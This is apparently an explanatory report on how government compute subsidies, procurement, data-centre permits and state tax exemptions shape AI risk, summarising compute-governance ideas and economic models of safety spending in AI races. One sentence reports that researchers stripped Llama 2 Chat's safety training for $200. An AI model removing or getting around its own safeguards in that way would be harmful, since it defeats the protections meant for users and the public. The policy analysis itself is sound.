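# How government compute subsidies, cloud procurement and permits affect AI risk

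## Subsidies, procurement and permits, and how each can affect AI risk

Governments shape the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by paying for part of the computing power that researchers and firms use, and by buying cloud services and AI systems for their own departments. They also decide where companies may build data centres and, in some cases, whether a company may release an AI system. Officials mostly make these decisions for reasons other than AI risk, such as jobs, research, cheaper public services or the load on the local grid. But the decisions also affect the risks that people misuse advanced AI systems, that developers lose control of them, that thieves or foreign states steal the models, and that governments and economies come to depend dangerously on a few firms.

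### Compute and why it matters

"Compute" means the chips, data centres and running time needed to train and operate AI systems. Training a model on large amounts of data produces a set of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Running a trained model for users, called inference, takes little compute per request, but there are so many requests that inference accounts for most AI compute.

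More compute has reliably produced more capable models. Researchers describe this relation with "scaling laws", in which a model's error on its training task falls roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion. The laws predict average error much better than they predict particular skills, which can appear abruptly. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. The compute a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so developers spent more to make up the rest of the growth.

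The leading AI supercomputers are very large industrial plants. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest in March 2025, the Colossus system of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips, a hardware cost of about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Only a handful of organisations can pay for training at that scale, and they produce the frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

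AI capabilities also depend on algorithms, which are improving. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability halves every eight months. A university cluster that is harmless today could therefore train a more worrying model in a few years. Training the most capable models will stay expensive for as long as additional compute keeps improving them.

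### The instruments

A compute subsidy is public support that lowers the price of compute for its user or builder through grants, loans, tax relief, cheap land or free machine time. For example, the European Union plans to cover part of the cost of seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres that companies would build and run. The European Commission puts the public share at 34%, but according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing the news site Reporter, the money covers only the AI chips, and companies would have to pay for the buildings, staff and electricity.

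Public compute is computing capacity that a government owns or pays for and allocates to researchers, firms or public bodies. The US National AI Research Resource and Britain's AI Research Resource both give academics machine time they could not afford at market prices. Public compute overlaps with subsidies, since free use of a public machine is also a price cut.

Procurement covers the rules and contracts by which governments buy goods and services. The familiar example is a ministry subscribing to an AI model, but a government purchase can also lead to a data centre being built. Before work on an AI gigafactory begins, the national government must commit to buying computing power from it worth at least as much as the EU's contribution. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, drawing on Politico, describes government support as essential for persuading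 hesitant private investors.

"Building permit" here means any official approval that a data centre needs, including land use approval, environmental clearance, a lease of public land or a grid connection. Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich* reports that a data centre project in Poland takes about 49 months on average, including about 25 months of waiting for decisions, appeals and sign-offs from around 20 public bodies. The figures come from the Polish data centre association, which is campaigning for a 12-month limit and so has an interest in making the delay look long.

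A deployment permit is the official permission a developer needs before releasing or operating an AI system. Sastry and colleagues outline one version, in which a developer planning a large deployment on rented machines must submit an audit of the model before the cloud provider grants access. Regulators, rather than the provider, would set the conditions. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to report safety tests and serious incidents, with the strictest duties for models whose training took more than 10^25 elementary calculations. These duties are weaker than a permit because they do not by themselves make release depend on a regulator's consent.

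### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Most of these instruments are much older than modern AI, but the idea that governments could deliberately use compute to influence AI development is newer. Its standard framework comes from Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a range of universities and institutes. They start from the fact that compute is physical. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset at almost no cost, but a large cluster of chips is hard to hide, its owner can keep others from using it, and an inspector can count the chips and measure their speed. The supply chain is also very narrow. According to BlueDot Impact, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the world's advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues derive three things that governments could do with compute from these properties.

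Visibility means knowing who is developing and deploying powerful AI. Governments could improve it by keeping a register of advanced chips or requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers. The United States took a similar approach in October 2023, when an executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the location of large computing clusters. The government has since revoked the order.

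Allocation means influencing which systems get built, when and by whom. The main examples are investing in national AI supercomputers and dividing up time on them. Allocation also includes export controls, which deny chips to rivals, and more radical ideas, such as a public reserve that would buy up new chips and release them at a chosen pace.

Enforcement means preventing or responding to rule violations. A cloud provider could cut off a customer who trains a prohibited model. Other proposals would build the rule into the hardware, with chips that can't be connected into large clusters or that run only after several parties have cryptographically approved the job. Researchers who describe these technical schemes call them highly speculative and disagree about which of the mechanisms they discuss, if any, would be desirable.

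Subsidies and public compute programs allocate computing power. If a government attaches conditions to the money, it also gains visibility, because recipients must report what they train, and some enforcement power, because it can stop the funding. Requiring a building permit gives the government notice of a planned cluster and a chance to refuse it. Requiring a deployment permit is closer to pure enforcement.

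The framework works on large users of compute, so it misses risks from smaller ones, and every one of these instruments has the same limitation. AlphaFold 2, the protein-folding system, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations, roughly a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. After Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 Chat model, researchers removed the safety training with $200 and one graphics chip. Grant conditions and zoning decisions would not have affected either case.

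### Six routes from instrument to risk

The five instruments affect AI risk through six factors: how much compute is available and when, who holds it, how much developers spend on safety, how well they guard their models, what the government can see and demand, and how much it depends on its suppliers. Each instrument can push any of these factors in either direction.

Subsidies and permits affect how much computing capacity is built and when. Grants and quick permits speed up construction, and Sastry and colleagues think that state support for chip manufacturing has probably already accelerated AI. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research to catch up. But a government can also direct the subsidised machines to defensive work, such as finding software flaws before attackers do or preparing for engineered pathogens. The subsidy may then lower risk even though it adds computing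 capacity. Refusing a permit can give safety research more time, but it can also send the data centre to a country with weaker rules.

In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of existing capacity, but Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. Public compute can counter this concentration and give independent scientists the means to check companies' claims. Providing it as credits with the big cloud companies is quicker, but it strengthens the firms whose dominance it was meant to reduce. Wider access also means that more groups can train powerful models, and each of them needs oversight.

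How much developers spend on safety depends partly on the "safety tax", the performance or money they give up to make a system safe. Cheaper compute could make that sacrifice easier to bear, but developers could equally use it to build a larger model, particularly if a competitor is receiving the same help. Economists have modelled this choice formally. Procurement also affects safety spending, because developers who pay for testing gain an advantage when buyers insist on tested systems and lose out when buyers look only at price and speed.

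Protecting models from theft is expensive and brings no immediate return, so it is a natural condition for a grant, lease or contract. But public programmes can also increase the number of places from which someone might steal a model. Sastry and colleagues' idea of a joint international AI project faces this problem, because sending the weights to licensed organisations in each member country would require extremely strong security at every one of them. Slowing AI development might be warranted if leading developers cannot keep their models from terrorists or hostile states.

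A data centre that costs billions needs approval from planning and power authorities long before anyone trains a model in it, so permits give a government early notice of large projects. Officials cannot tell from the permit files what the machines are later used for, because most AI development takes place on rented chips and only the operator knows who the tenants are. A government can get that information by requiring test results, usage records or rights of inspection in its contracts and grants. It must then protect what it collects, because a regulator that holds every developer's training plans is an attractive target for spies. A less obvious risk is that a government has a reason not to press a company hard if it has put money into the company's project or runs its own services on the company's model.

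Dependence is the route to risk that European governments talk about most. Compute in foreign or foreign-owned data centres exposes its users to espionage, price rises and political pressure, and three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate the cloud market outside China. Building at home removes only some of that exposure, because the gigafactories would still run on American chips (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). Through procurement, governments can spread orders among suppliers and keep competitors in business, or they can commit a whole administration to one provider that it later finds too costly to leave.

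### Public money beside private money

How much these measures matter depends on their scale relative to private spending, which is now very large. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an analyst's running tally of company guidance, puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, the four technology companies that spend the most, at $720–740 billion as of late October. That is nearly three times the total two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) confirms the Amazon and Microsoft figures. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI and others, expects to spend another $90–95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year, according to *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (IBTimes Australia).

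The EU's AI gigafactory plan is among the largest public compute programmes, at €10 billion (ABC News, *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). That sum includes the member states' matching funds (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). The EU hopes private investors will add another €20 billion.

| Spender | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | 2026 |
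| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | 2026 |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 2026 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 2026 |
| The four companies together | $720–740 billion | 2026 |
| EU gigafactories, planned public funding | about €10 billion ($11.4 billion) | several years |
| EU gigafactories, EU money available now | about €1 billion | first phase |

In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent more than $210 billion. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the whole planned public contribution to the gigafactories in about five days. The comparison is rough, since company capital spending includes things other than AI. Of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business. The European figure is also uncertain. The EU has promised €5 billion, but four-fifths of that depends on a 2028–2034 budget that politicians have not yet agreed, and 18 of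 the 27 member states had pledged only about €3 billion between them. Fakti reports that construction has not begun and that some of the companies expected to benefit now doubt whether to take part, mainly because few firms want to rent machines to train their own models. Even the roughly $50 billion that the United States set aside for chip manufacturing in its CHIPS Act, which pays for factories and not computing time, is only about a quarter of what the four companies spent in those three months.

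A subsidy on the European scale is small compared with these sums, so it can do little to increase the world's total stock of compute. It has much more influence over which universities and smaller firms get compute, and on what terms. Subsidies to the largest companies may achieve little additionality, the part of a subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy, because a company already committed to spending $200 billion may take the grant without doing anything extra.

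Permits differ from subsidies and procurement because they govern things that money cannot quickly buy. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion after capacity due from other firms was delayed, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Pilz and colleagues expect electric power to be the main constraint on further growth, with the leading system needing nine gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. An authority that controls a grid connection may therefore have more influence over the pace of a frontier project than a ministry offering a billion euros in subsidies. Subsidies and procurement could gain influence if private money runs short. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which makes a tax break or a guaranteed government customer more useful to them than it was two years ago.

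## What economic models say about cheaper compute and safety spending

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a simplified model of a race to build a powerful and potentially dangerous system, in which developers can use cheaper compute for safety or for capability. In this model, cheaper compute can increase or decrease safety, depending mainly on how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable.

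### The race

Each developer in the model buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance and safety. Xp is the compute that goes into making the system more capable, and Xs is the compute that goes into making it safe. Two formulas turn these amounts into results:

p = B · Xp^β

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

Here p is the system's performance and s is its safety, while B and A are the developer's skill at producing each. The exponents β and α describe how quickly performance and safety rise with extra compute. If β is 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times as much compute to double performance.

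The exponent θ (theta) represents the safety tax. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer spends more on safety. When θ is zero, performance and safety do not conflict. θ can be negative if only safe systems do well in the market. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

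The variable s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance. In the main version of the model, each developer can cause a disaster independently of the others, so their chances of avoiding one multiply. Two developers at 90% each leave an 81% chance of no disaster. In an alternative version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. The winner receives a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody receives it and every developer pays a cost, d. This gives developers a selfish reason to spend on safety. But safety also protects their rivals' chances of the prize, which they do not care about, while performance reduces those rivals' chances of winning. Developers also ignore harm to people outside the race. Each developer chooses the Xs and Xp that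 maximize its expected profit, given the others' choices. Jensen and colleagues use a computer to find the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no developer could gain by changing only its own choice.

### When cheaper compute lowers safety

Substituting the formula for p into the formula for s shows how safety depends on the two amounts of compute:

s = (A / B^θ) · Xs^α · Xp^(−θβ)

Suppose compute becomes cheap enough for a developer to multiply both amounts by c. The extra safety work multiplies s by c^α, and the extra performance divides it by c^(θβ). Together:

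s(cXs, cXp) = c^(α−θβ) · s(Xs, Xp)

The larger system is safer if α is greater than θβ, but less safe if α is less than θβ, even though the developer still devotes the same share of its compute to safety and a larger amount in total.

If α = β = 0.5, for example, the dividing line is θ = 1. A developer starts with a 90% chance of no disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, and doubles its compute without changing the split. At θ = 1.5, the odds are multiplied by 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84, so they fall to about 7.6 to 1 and the chance of no disaster falls to about 88%. At θ = 0.5, the odds are multiplied by about 1.19 and the chance rises to about 91%.

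These small changes compound. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training compute doubles about every six months, which would mean ten doublings in five years. If the split stayed the same, the chance of no disaster would be about 61% at θ = 1.5 and 98% at θ = 0.5. To keep that chance steady at θ = 1.5, the developer would have to multiply its safety compute by about 2.8 each time it doubled its performance compute.

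Real developers can change the split, and so can those in the model. As their systems become less safe, another unit of safety work becomes more valuable to them, which gives them a reason to move some compute in that direction. Jensen and colleagues find that this does not reverse the result. Their Claim 1 is that, when developers are identical and pay the same price, dearer compute raises the chance of a safe outcome if and only if θ is greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction gives the condition the wrong way round, but the formal claim and the scaling equation agree.)

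A general compute subsidy cuts r, so it lowers safety when θ is above that line and raises it when θ is below. Policies that make compute more expensive, such as a tax or a limit on new data centres, have the opposite effects. People who oppose subsidies because they speed up a dangerous race are assuming that θ is high. If θ is low, making compute scarcer would make developers' systems less safe.

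### Subsidising one developer

Governments seldom change the price of compute for everyone. They give grants and free machine time to chosen recipients, and the remaining claims are about who should receive them.

Claim 2 is that a government can make a safe outcome as close to certain as it likes by making compute cheap enough for a single developer, provided that a disaster would leave the developers worse off. Jensen and colleagues hold one developer's price constant and gradually lower the other's. Unless θ is low, safety at first gets worse, because the subsidized developer uses much of its cheaper compute to race harder. As the subsidized developer's price approaches zero, its rival can hardly compete, so it no longer needs to worry about losing and can use its almost free compute for safety.

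Actual subsidies are small compared with the leading companies' own spending, so they are much more likely to fall in the range where safety gets worse. A subsidy large enough to end the race would also leave one developer in control of the technology. The model doesn't account for this, although dependence on a single firm is one of the risks governments are trying to avoid.

Claim 3 deals with developers of unequal skill. In Jensen and colleagues' illustration, one developer is twice as productive at turning compute into performance, and whoever receives the subsidy pays half price. With a moderately strong safety tax, it is best to subsidise the leader, because a larger lead eases the competitive pressure on it and it spends more on safety. Subsidising the weaker developer would bring the two level and encourage both to spend less on safety. If the safety tax is very strong, it is better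 not to give either developer a subsidy of this size.

With a low θ, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but a subsidy to the leader forces the weaker one to invest less in safety to keep up. Subsidising the weaker developer is then safer if either developer can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, subsidising the leader is better whenever θ is above −1. Programmes that give compute to smaller firms to reduce concentration may therefore make the race more dangerous where the safety tax is substantial and those firms compete at the frontier.

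Claim 4 only partly supports the intuition that a government should favour the more careful developer. Jensen and colleagues call a developer careful if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. In their example, the true value of A is 10. The careful developer knows this, while its rival believes that A is higher and so that safety is easy to achieve. Subsidising the careful developer is better if the rival is sufficiently overconfident, but this claim holds only when only the winner can cause a disaster. If the developers' beliefs are closer together, subsidising the overconfident one can be safer.

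This kind of backfiring is easiest to understand when a "careful" developer is one that expects to lose more in a disaster. If two firms are nearly level and one is somewhat more careful, a modest grant to the careful firm improves its performance, and the other firm moves compute out of safety to keep up. The careful firm may be unable to make up for this, since its own precautions don't prevent a disaster at its rival. If the grant goes to the less careful firm instead, that firm gains a lead and can compete a little less hard, while the careful firm is unwilling to sacrifice much safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the less careful firm is better under many, though not all, settings of the model. When they make safety ten times easier to produce and performance half as easy, subsidising the careful firm becomes the better choice at high values of θ.

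All the developers in these examples want to win. Jensen and colleagues note that the argument about careful developers does not apply to a developer that cares only about safety, so it does not count against giving compute to a university group that studies how AI systems fail. In the model, the government also knows everything about the firms, including what they believe. A real government would have to work out how careful each applicant is, and every applicant would have a reason to appear careful.

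### How far to trust the results

The scaling equation follows from algebra, but the four claims have no mathematical proof. Jensen and colleagues tested each one by solving the model for a finite set of parameter values and accepted it if it held for all of them. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model's behaviour, but a claim could still fail at values they did not try.

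Claim 2 also depends on the prize being fixed. In the model, the winner earns the same however much better its system is than the others, so a developer without serious rivals has little reason to keep improving performance. Real companies can earn more from better systems and may want them sooner for their own sake. A heavily subsidised leader might therefore keep putting its compute into performance, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the claim would then not be strictly true.

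The model also assumes that developers cannot enter or leave the race. A real subsidy may bring in firms that could not otherwise take part, and each newcomer adds its own risk. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, going from two developers to three lowers the overall chance of avoiding one from 81% to 73%, even if nobody changes their behaviour. The model leaves out this effect, which matters most for subsidies to start-ups.

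The model treats compute as the only input, whereas real developers also need researchers and data. Jensen and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that a firm can respond more easily to a change in the price of machines than to a change in wages. But the omission could bias the answer. If safety work depends more on scarce specialists than performance work does, extra compute helps safety less. This lowers α and therefore the dividing line α/β, which makes cheaper compute more likely to do harm.

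The largest gap is that Jensen and colleagues have no measured value of θ. They note that researchers had studied how performance scales with compute far more than how safety does. They cite two papers on language models, Askell et al. (2021) and Bai et al. (2022), as evidence that results on some safety benchmarks follow a power law. They also report that harmlessness improved with model size at a similar rate to helpfulness in Bai et al.'s tests. If that held for safety in general, θ would probably be low enough for cheaper compute to help.

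This evidence is encouraging but thin. Model size is only a rough stand-in for compute, and a score for harmless answers is very different from the odds of avoiding a disaster. A more capable model might refuse more bad requests but do much more damage when it fails. A more direct test would be to train models of increasing size, always with the same share of compute going to safety, and record how the odds of avoiding failure change. On a log-log plot of those odds against compute, the slope would be α − θβ, and its sign would show whether that kind of failure becomes more or less likely as compute grows. Researchers could run this test for frequent failures, such as answering a dangerous request that a user has disguised, but not for disasters that have never happened.

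### Why earmarking may fail

If general subsidies are risky, a government could subsidize compute for safety work only, but developers can use the same chips for other work. Jensen and colleagues see moral hazard here even when the government knows everything about the developers, because it cannot ensure that they use a discount as intended.

Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute and uses 20 for safety and 80 for performance. The government gives it 20 more units on the condition that they go to safety. The firm moves its existing safety work onto the new machines and uses the 20 units this frees for performance. An auditor would confirm that the firm had used the grant as agreed, but the firm would still be using only 20 units for safety, and its compute for performance would have risen to 100.

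With the earlier exponents of 0.5, θ = 1 and starting odds of 9 to 1, the firm's chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 90% to about 89%. If it had kept its own 20 units in safety, the chance would have risen to about 93%. The government would have recorded the whole grant as safety spending, but the effect would have been a more capable and slightly less safe system.

This is the extreme case, because a firm with 120 units might want to spend more than 20 of them on safety anyway. But the earmark guarantees very little extra safety spending unless the grant is larger than the amount the firm would have spent without it. A grant of 30 units would guarantee only 10 more than the 20 the firm would have spent. The same thing happens with other subsidies. In Malawi, farmers who received subsidised fertiliser bought less of it commercially, according to research by Ricker-Gilbert and colleagues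 that Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*.

A better condition would cover the firm's total safety compute. In the example, the government would require the firm to use 40 units for safety, including 20 of its own. The government would need to know how much compute the firm was using for safety before it applied, and the firm would have an incentive to understate this. It would also need a strict definition of safety work, since training a chatbot to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Jensen and colleagues suggest further research on contracts in which developers commit to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute. Giving the compute to safety researchers who are not building competing systems avoids much of the problem, because they have no performance work to expand.

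### Rewards and penalties

A government can also tie the incentive to a developer's behaviour, by taxing unsafe development or subsidising safe development. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models incentives that come from rival developers. They slow down a careless competitor by reporting it or refusing to cooperate, or speed up a careful one by sharing staff and knowledge. This changes the speed of development rather than its price, and the developer that applies the incentive gives up some of its own speed. Jensen and colleagues cite the paper as a study of taxes and subsidies, but its model is less direct than that description suggests.

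In each round of Han and colleagues' race, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money and time, or ignores them and moves faster. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful. If a careless developer wins, there is some probability that a disaster wipes out everything it has gained. With v for the speed of careless developers relative to careful ones, the race has three zones:

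- If the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3v), developers take precautions without any outside pressure.
- If the risk is between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), they would be better off as a group if everyone took precautions, but careless developers keep winning and others copy them.
- If the risk is below 1 − 1/v, the group does better by accepting it and moving fast.

When careless developers are one and a half times as fast, these boundaries are at risks of about 78% and 33%.

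Intervention is needed only in the middle zone. Penalties usually work better there, and they can help even if the developer imposing them loses as much speed as it takes from the offender. Rewards do better only when large and very efficient, for example when a developer gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a careful rival's. But strong penalties, unlike rewards, also discourage fast development in the low-risk zone, where Han and colleagues consider it beneficial. They therefore prefer rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is and penalties when it is clearly dangerous.

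How far this applies to AI risk depends on who is harmed in a disaster. In Han and colleagues' model, only the careless developer is harmed, by losing its own gains, which is why the group can be better off accepting a risk of almost one in three. If a failure could also injure the public, carelessness would be acceptable in fewer cases and over-regulation would be less of a danger. The argument for preferring rewards is more convincing for a product that might embarrass its maker than for a system that might help someone build a weapon.

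The boundaries depend on relative speed, so a subsidy that sped up every developer equally would not move them. Subsidized compute would reward precautions only if the government could tell which developers take them and gave compute only to those developers.

### Developers and the firms that build on their models

Typically, one company develops a general-purpose AI model and others adapt it for uses such as legal research or customer service. Safety then depends on at least two firms, and each may leave the safety work to the other.

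*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a government that sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the adapting firm or both. In the model, a weak minimum for the adapting firm alone can make the final product less safe. A simplified version shows how. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the firms share equally, and each firm's cost is half the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds 1 unit, so the product's safety level is 2 and each firm's profit is 1.5.

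Suppose the government now requires the adapting firm to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8. The developer can add nothing, because it knows the adapting firm must make up the difference. The developer's profit rises to 1.8, while the adapting firm pays 1.62 to meet the requirement and keeps only 0.18. The rule has lowered the product's safety from 2 to 1.8, even though the product met the requirement before the rule existed. If the government also requires the developer to add at least 1 unit, safety returns to 2. Laufer and colleagues find more generally that well-chosen minimums for both firms can raise safety and leave both better off.

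Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, does not find this backfiring effect. In Tsoy's model, several competing firms adapt one developer's AI model, and minimum standards for either side never reduce total safety investment, although very strict ones can drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost formula and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree how to share revenue before the developer does any safety work, while in Tsoy's they negotiate the developer's fee afterwards, so the developer can charge for some of the expense it has saved them. Whether a weak rule backfires may therefore depend on how real contracts divide those savings, which neither paper measures.

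Tsoy also considers audits, fines and subsidies. Audits enforce the minimum standards, and Tsoy assumes they work perfectly. Fines make accidents more expensive, which raises safety investment but reduces profits. Subsidies raise both investment and profits at public expense, but only if they go to the right firm. The adapting firms in the model aim for a total level of safety and add whatever the developer has not supplied. If they want a level of 100 and the developer provides 30, they add 70. A subsidy that raises the developer's contribution to 50 lets them cut theirs to 50, so the total stays at 100. The government would do better to subsidise the adapting firms, unless the developer already provides so much that they add nothing.

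These subsidies lower the cost of safety training but not the general price of compute. Tsoy assumes that the probability of an accident falls as a power law as developers add safety data, and that adding this data does not make the model less useful. The power law comes from theory and general scaling research, so it does not provide the missing value of θ. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller failures, such as toxic language or unqualified legal advice.

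Two other models include subsidies but no measure of safety. In one, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025), the government pays part of a developer's compute costs for adapting AI models to customers' data. Consumers always gain from better products, but their gain exceeds the public cost only if compute and data preparation are already fairly cheap and the subsidy rate is not too high. The calculation treats better quality purely as a benefit, so a subsidy could show a net gain even if it funded more capable systems that were harder to control.

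Xu and colleagues examine a subsidy, set per unit of use, for firms that adapt a developer's AI model. The developer may respond by raising its fee. In one numerical example, the developer initially charges a low fee of 0.8 to keep its customer from switching to a rival later. If a subsidy of 0.5 makes it change strategy, it raises the fee to 2.5, and the customer pays 2.0 after the subsidy, more than twice as much as before. The developer also shares less of the information that makes its model easy to adapt. This happens only under certain conditions, and under some others the subsidy benefits both developers and their customers.

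The models use "safety" and "subsidy" in such different senses that agreement or disagreement between them can be misleading:

| Model | Meaning of "safety" | What the incentive changes | Who pays for an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Odds of avoiding a disaster | Price of all the compute a developer buys | Every developer in the race |
| Han and colleagues | Taking precautions during development | Speed of a rival's development | The careless developer |
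| Laufer and colleagues | A product quality that brings in revenue | Minimum safety level; no subsidy | No accidents in the model |
| Tsoy | Fewer small accidents | Minimum levels, fines and the cost of safety training | The firm that adapts the model |
| Qian and colleagues | Not included | Developer's compute cost for adapting models | Not included |
| Xu and colleagues | Not included | Customer's cost per unit of model use | Not included |

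Only Jensen and colleagues include both a price of compute and a risk of disaster in their model, and they assume that the government can set the price each developer pays. Xu and colleagues' result gives reason to doubt that assumption when the supplier has market power. A cloud company that knows its customers are receiving public money may raise its prices and keep part of the subsidy. The price of compute would then fall by less than the government intended, and any effect on safety, good or bad, would also be smaller.

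## Public money for private data centres

Public support for private data centres usually goes to the company that builds or equips them, which may be an AI developer, a cloud provider or a landlord that rents space to both. In the United States, most of the support whose value is known comes as state and federal tax breaks.

### State sales-tax exemptions

A data centre normally owes sales tax when it buys servers, cooling systems and generators, and again when it replaces them. Around 38 to 40 states waive this tax, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. In Texas, a qualifying company is exempt from the state's 6.25% sales tax on equipment, software and electricity for up to 15 years, or 20 years for a larger project. Most servers need replacing every three to five years, so a company can avoid the tax on several rounds of purchases.

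States give up the sales tax on whatever a qualifying company buys, so the cost grows with the company's spending. The National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption* reports that Texas officials expected to lose $14.6 million in the 2014–15 budget cycle and now project a loss of $3.3 billion for 2028–29. WOWO's *Ohio lawmakers take another run at ending lucrative data center tax breaks* puts Ohio's loss in 2025 at more than $1.5 billion, against an original forecast of about $130 million a year. Wisconsin's legislators approved their exemption in 2023 although the budget summary listed its cost as "unknown", according to Isthmus' *How Wisconsin’s data center tax break came to be*. Fourteen states do not disclose how much they lose, according to a count by the watchdog group Good Jobs First, reported in States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report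 losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

| State | State revenue forgone, 2025 | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1.6 billion | $150 million invested, 50 well-paid jobs (2019 rules) |
| Ohio | over $1.5 billion | $100 million invested, $1.5 million annual payroll |
| Texas | over $1 billion | $200 million invested, 20 jobs, 100,000 square feet |
| Georgia | $474 million | $250 million invested, 25 jobs; less in small counties |

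The Virginia and Texas totals come from Bloomberg Government, and the Georgia figure comes from a state evaluation. Fortune (2026) cites an official estimate of $2.6 billion a year for Georgia, more than five times as much. Part of the gap may arise because the evaluation counts only state tax, while the exemption also covers local sales tax. Using the lower Georgia figure, the four states together gave up about $4.6 billion, roughly what the four biggest technology spenders now invest in two days.

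A few companies receive most of the benefit from Virginia's exemption. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group, reports that 56 companies claimed the exemption in 2025 and that five companies received 82% of the benefit in 2023. Since August 2025, Florida has limited its exemption to data centres with at least 100 megawatts of computing load, so it now supports only very large facilities, the kind most useful for training frontier models.

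The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that these exemptions are not subsidies, because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax. This is a reasonable argument about fair taxation, but it makes little difference to AI risk, because the exemption makes compute cheaper whatever other industries pay.

### What companies must do in return

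*Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study of Georgia's tax exemption written for the state auditor, compares the rules of eight southeastern states. The conditions it lists concern investment, jobs, wages and, in Florida, size. None requires a company to test its AI models, report what it trains or protect model weights. The conditions in Texas and Ohio are similar.

States already have some ways to enforce a security duty. Virginia makes each company sign an agreement and repay the tax if it misses its targets. Tenants of a shared data centre sign an agreement with the landlord, so a security condition could apply to the AI developer as well as the building's owner. Georgia can demand a bond of up to $20 million, which the company forfeits if it invests too little.

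Checking compliance would be harder. Texas has certified 138 data centres, and auditors have so far found that six of the 20 facilities they reviewed did not meet the law's requirements. Those requirements are fairly easy to check, because an auditor can count jobs and add up invoices. A state tax office would need help from security specialists to judge whether a spy could copy a model's weights.

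Lawmakers are now more interested in ending the exemptions than in adding conditions. In 2026, 28 of the 38 states with data centre incentives considered cutting or ending them, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). In Texas, 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect signed a repeal bill on the day its author filed it. Their main concerns are lost revenue and the load on the grid. Repeal would also affect AI risk if the exemptions have led companies to build more compute than they otherwise would have.

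### Federal tax relief, loans and shareholdings

Federal support is harder to add up because much of it comes through general tax and trade rules. *The Big AI State*, Chen's policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, cites an estimate that exempting computer equipment from tariffs cost the government $19 billion in 2025. That is about four times what the four states gave up, although the exemption covers computers for every purpose.

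A 2025 tax law also lets companies deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment from their taxable income in the year they buy it, instead of over several years. The total deduction is the same, but companies pay their tax later, so the rule works much like an interest-free loan. It is worth most to profitable companies that buy a lot of equipment.

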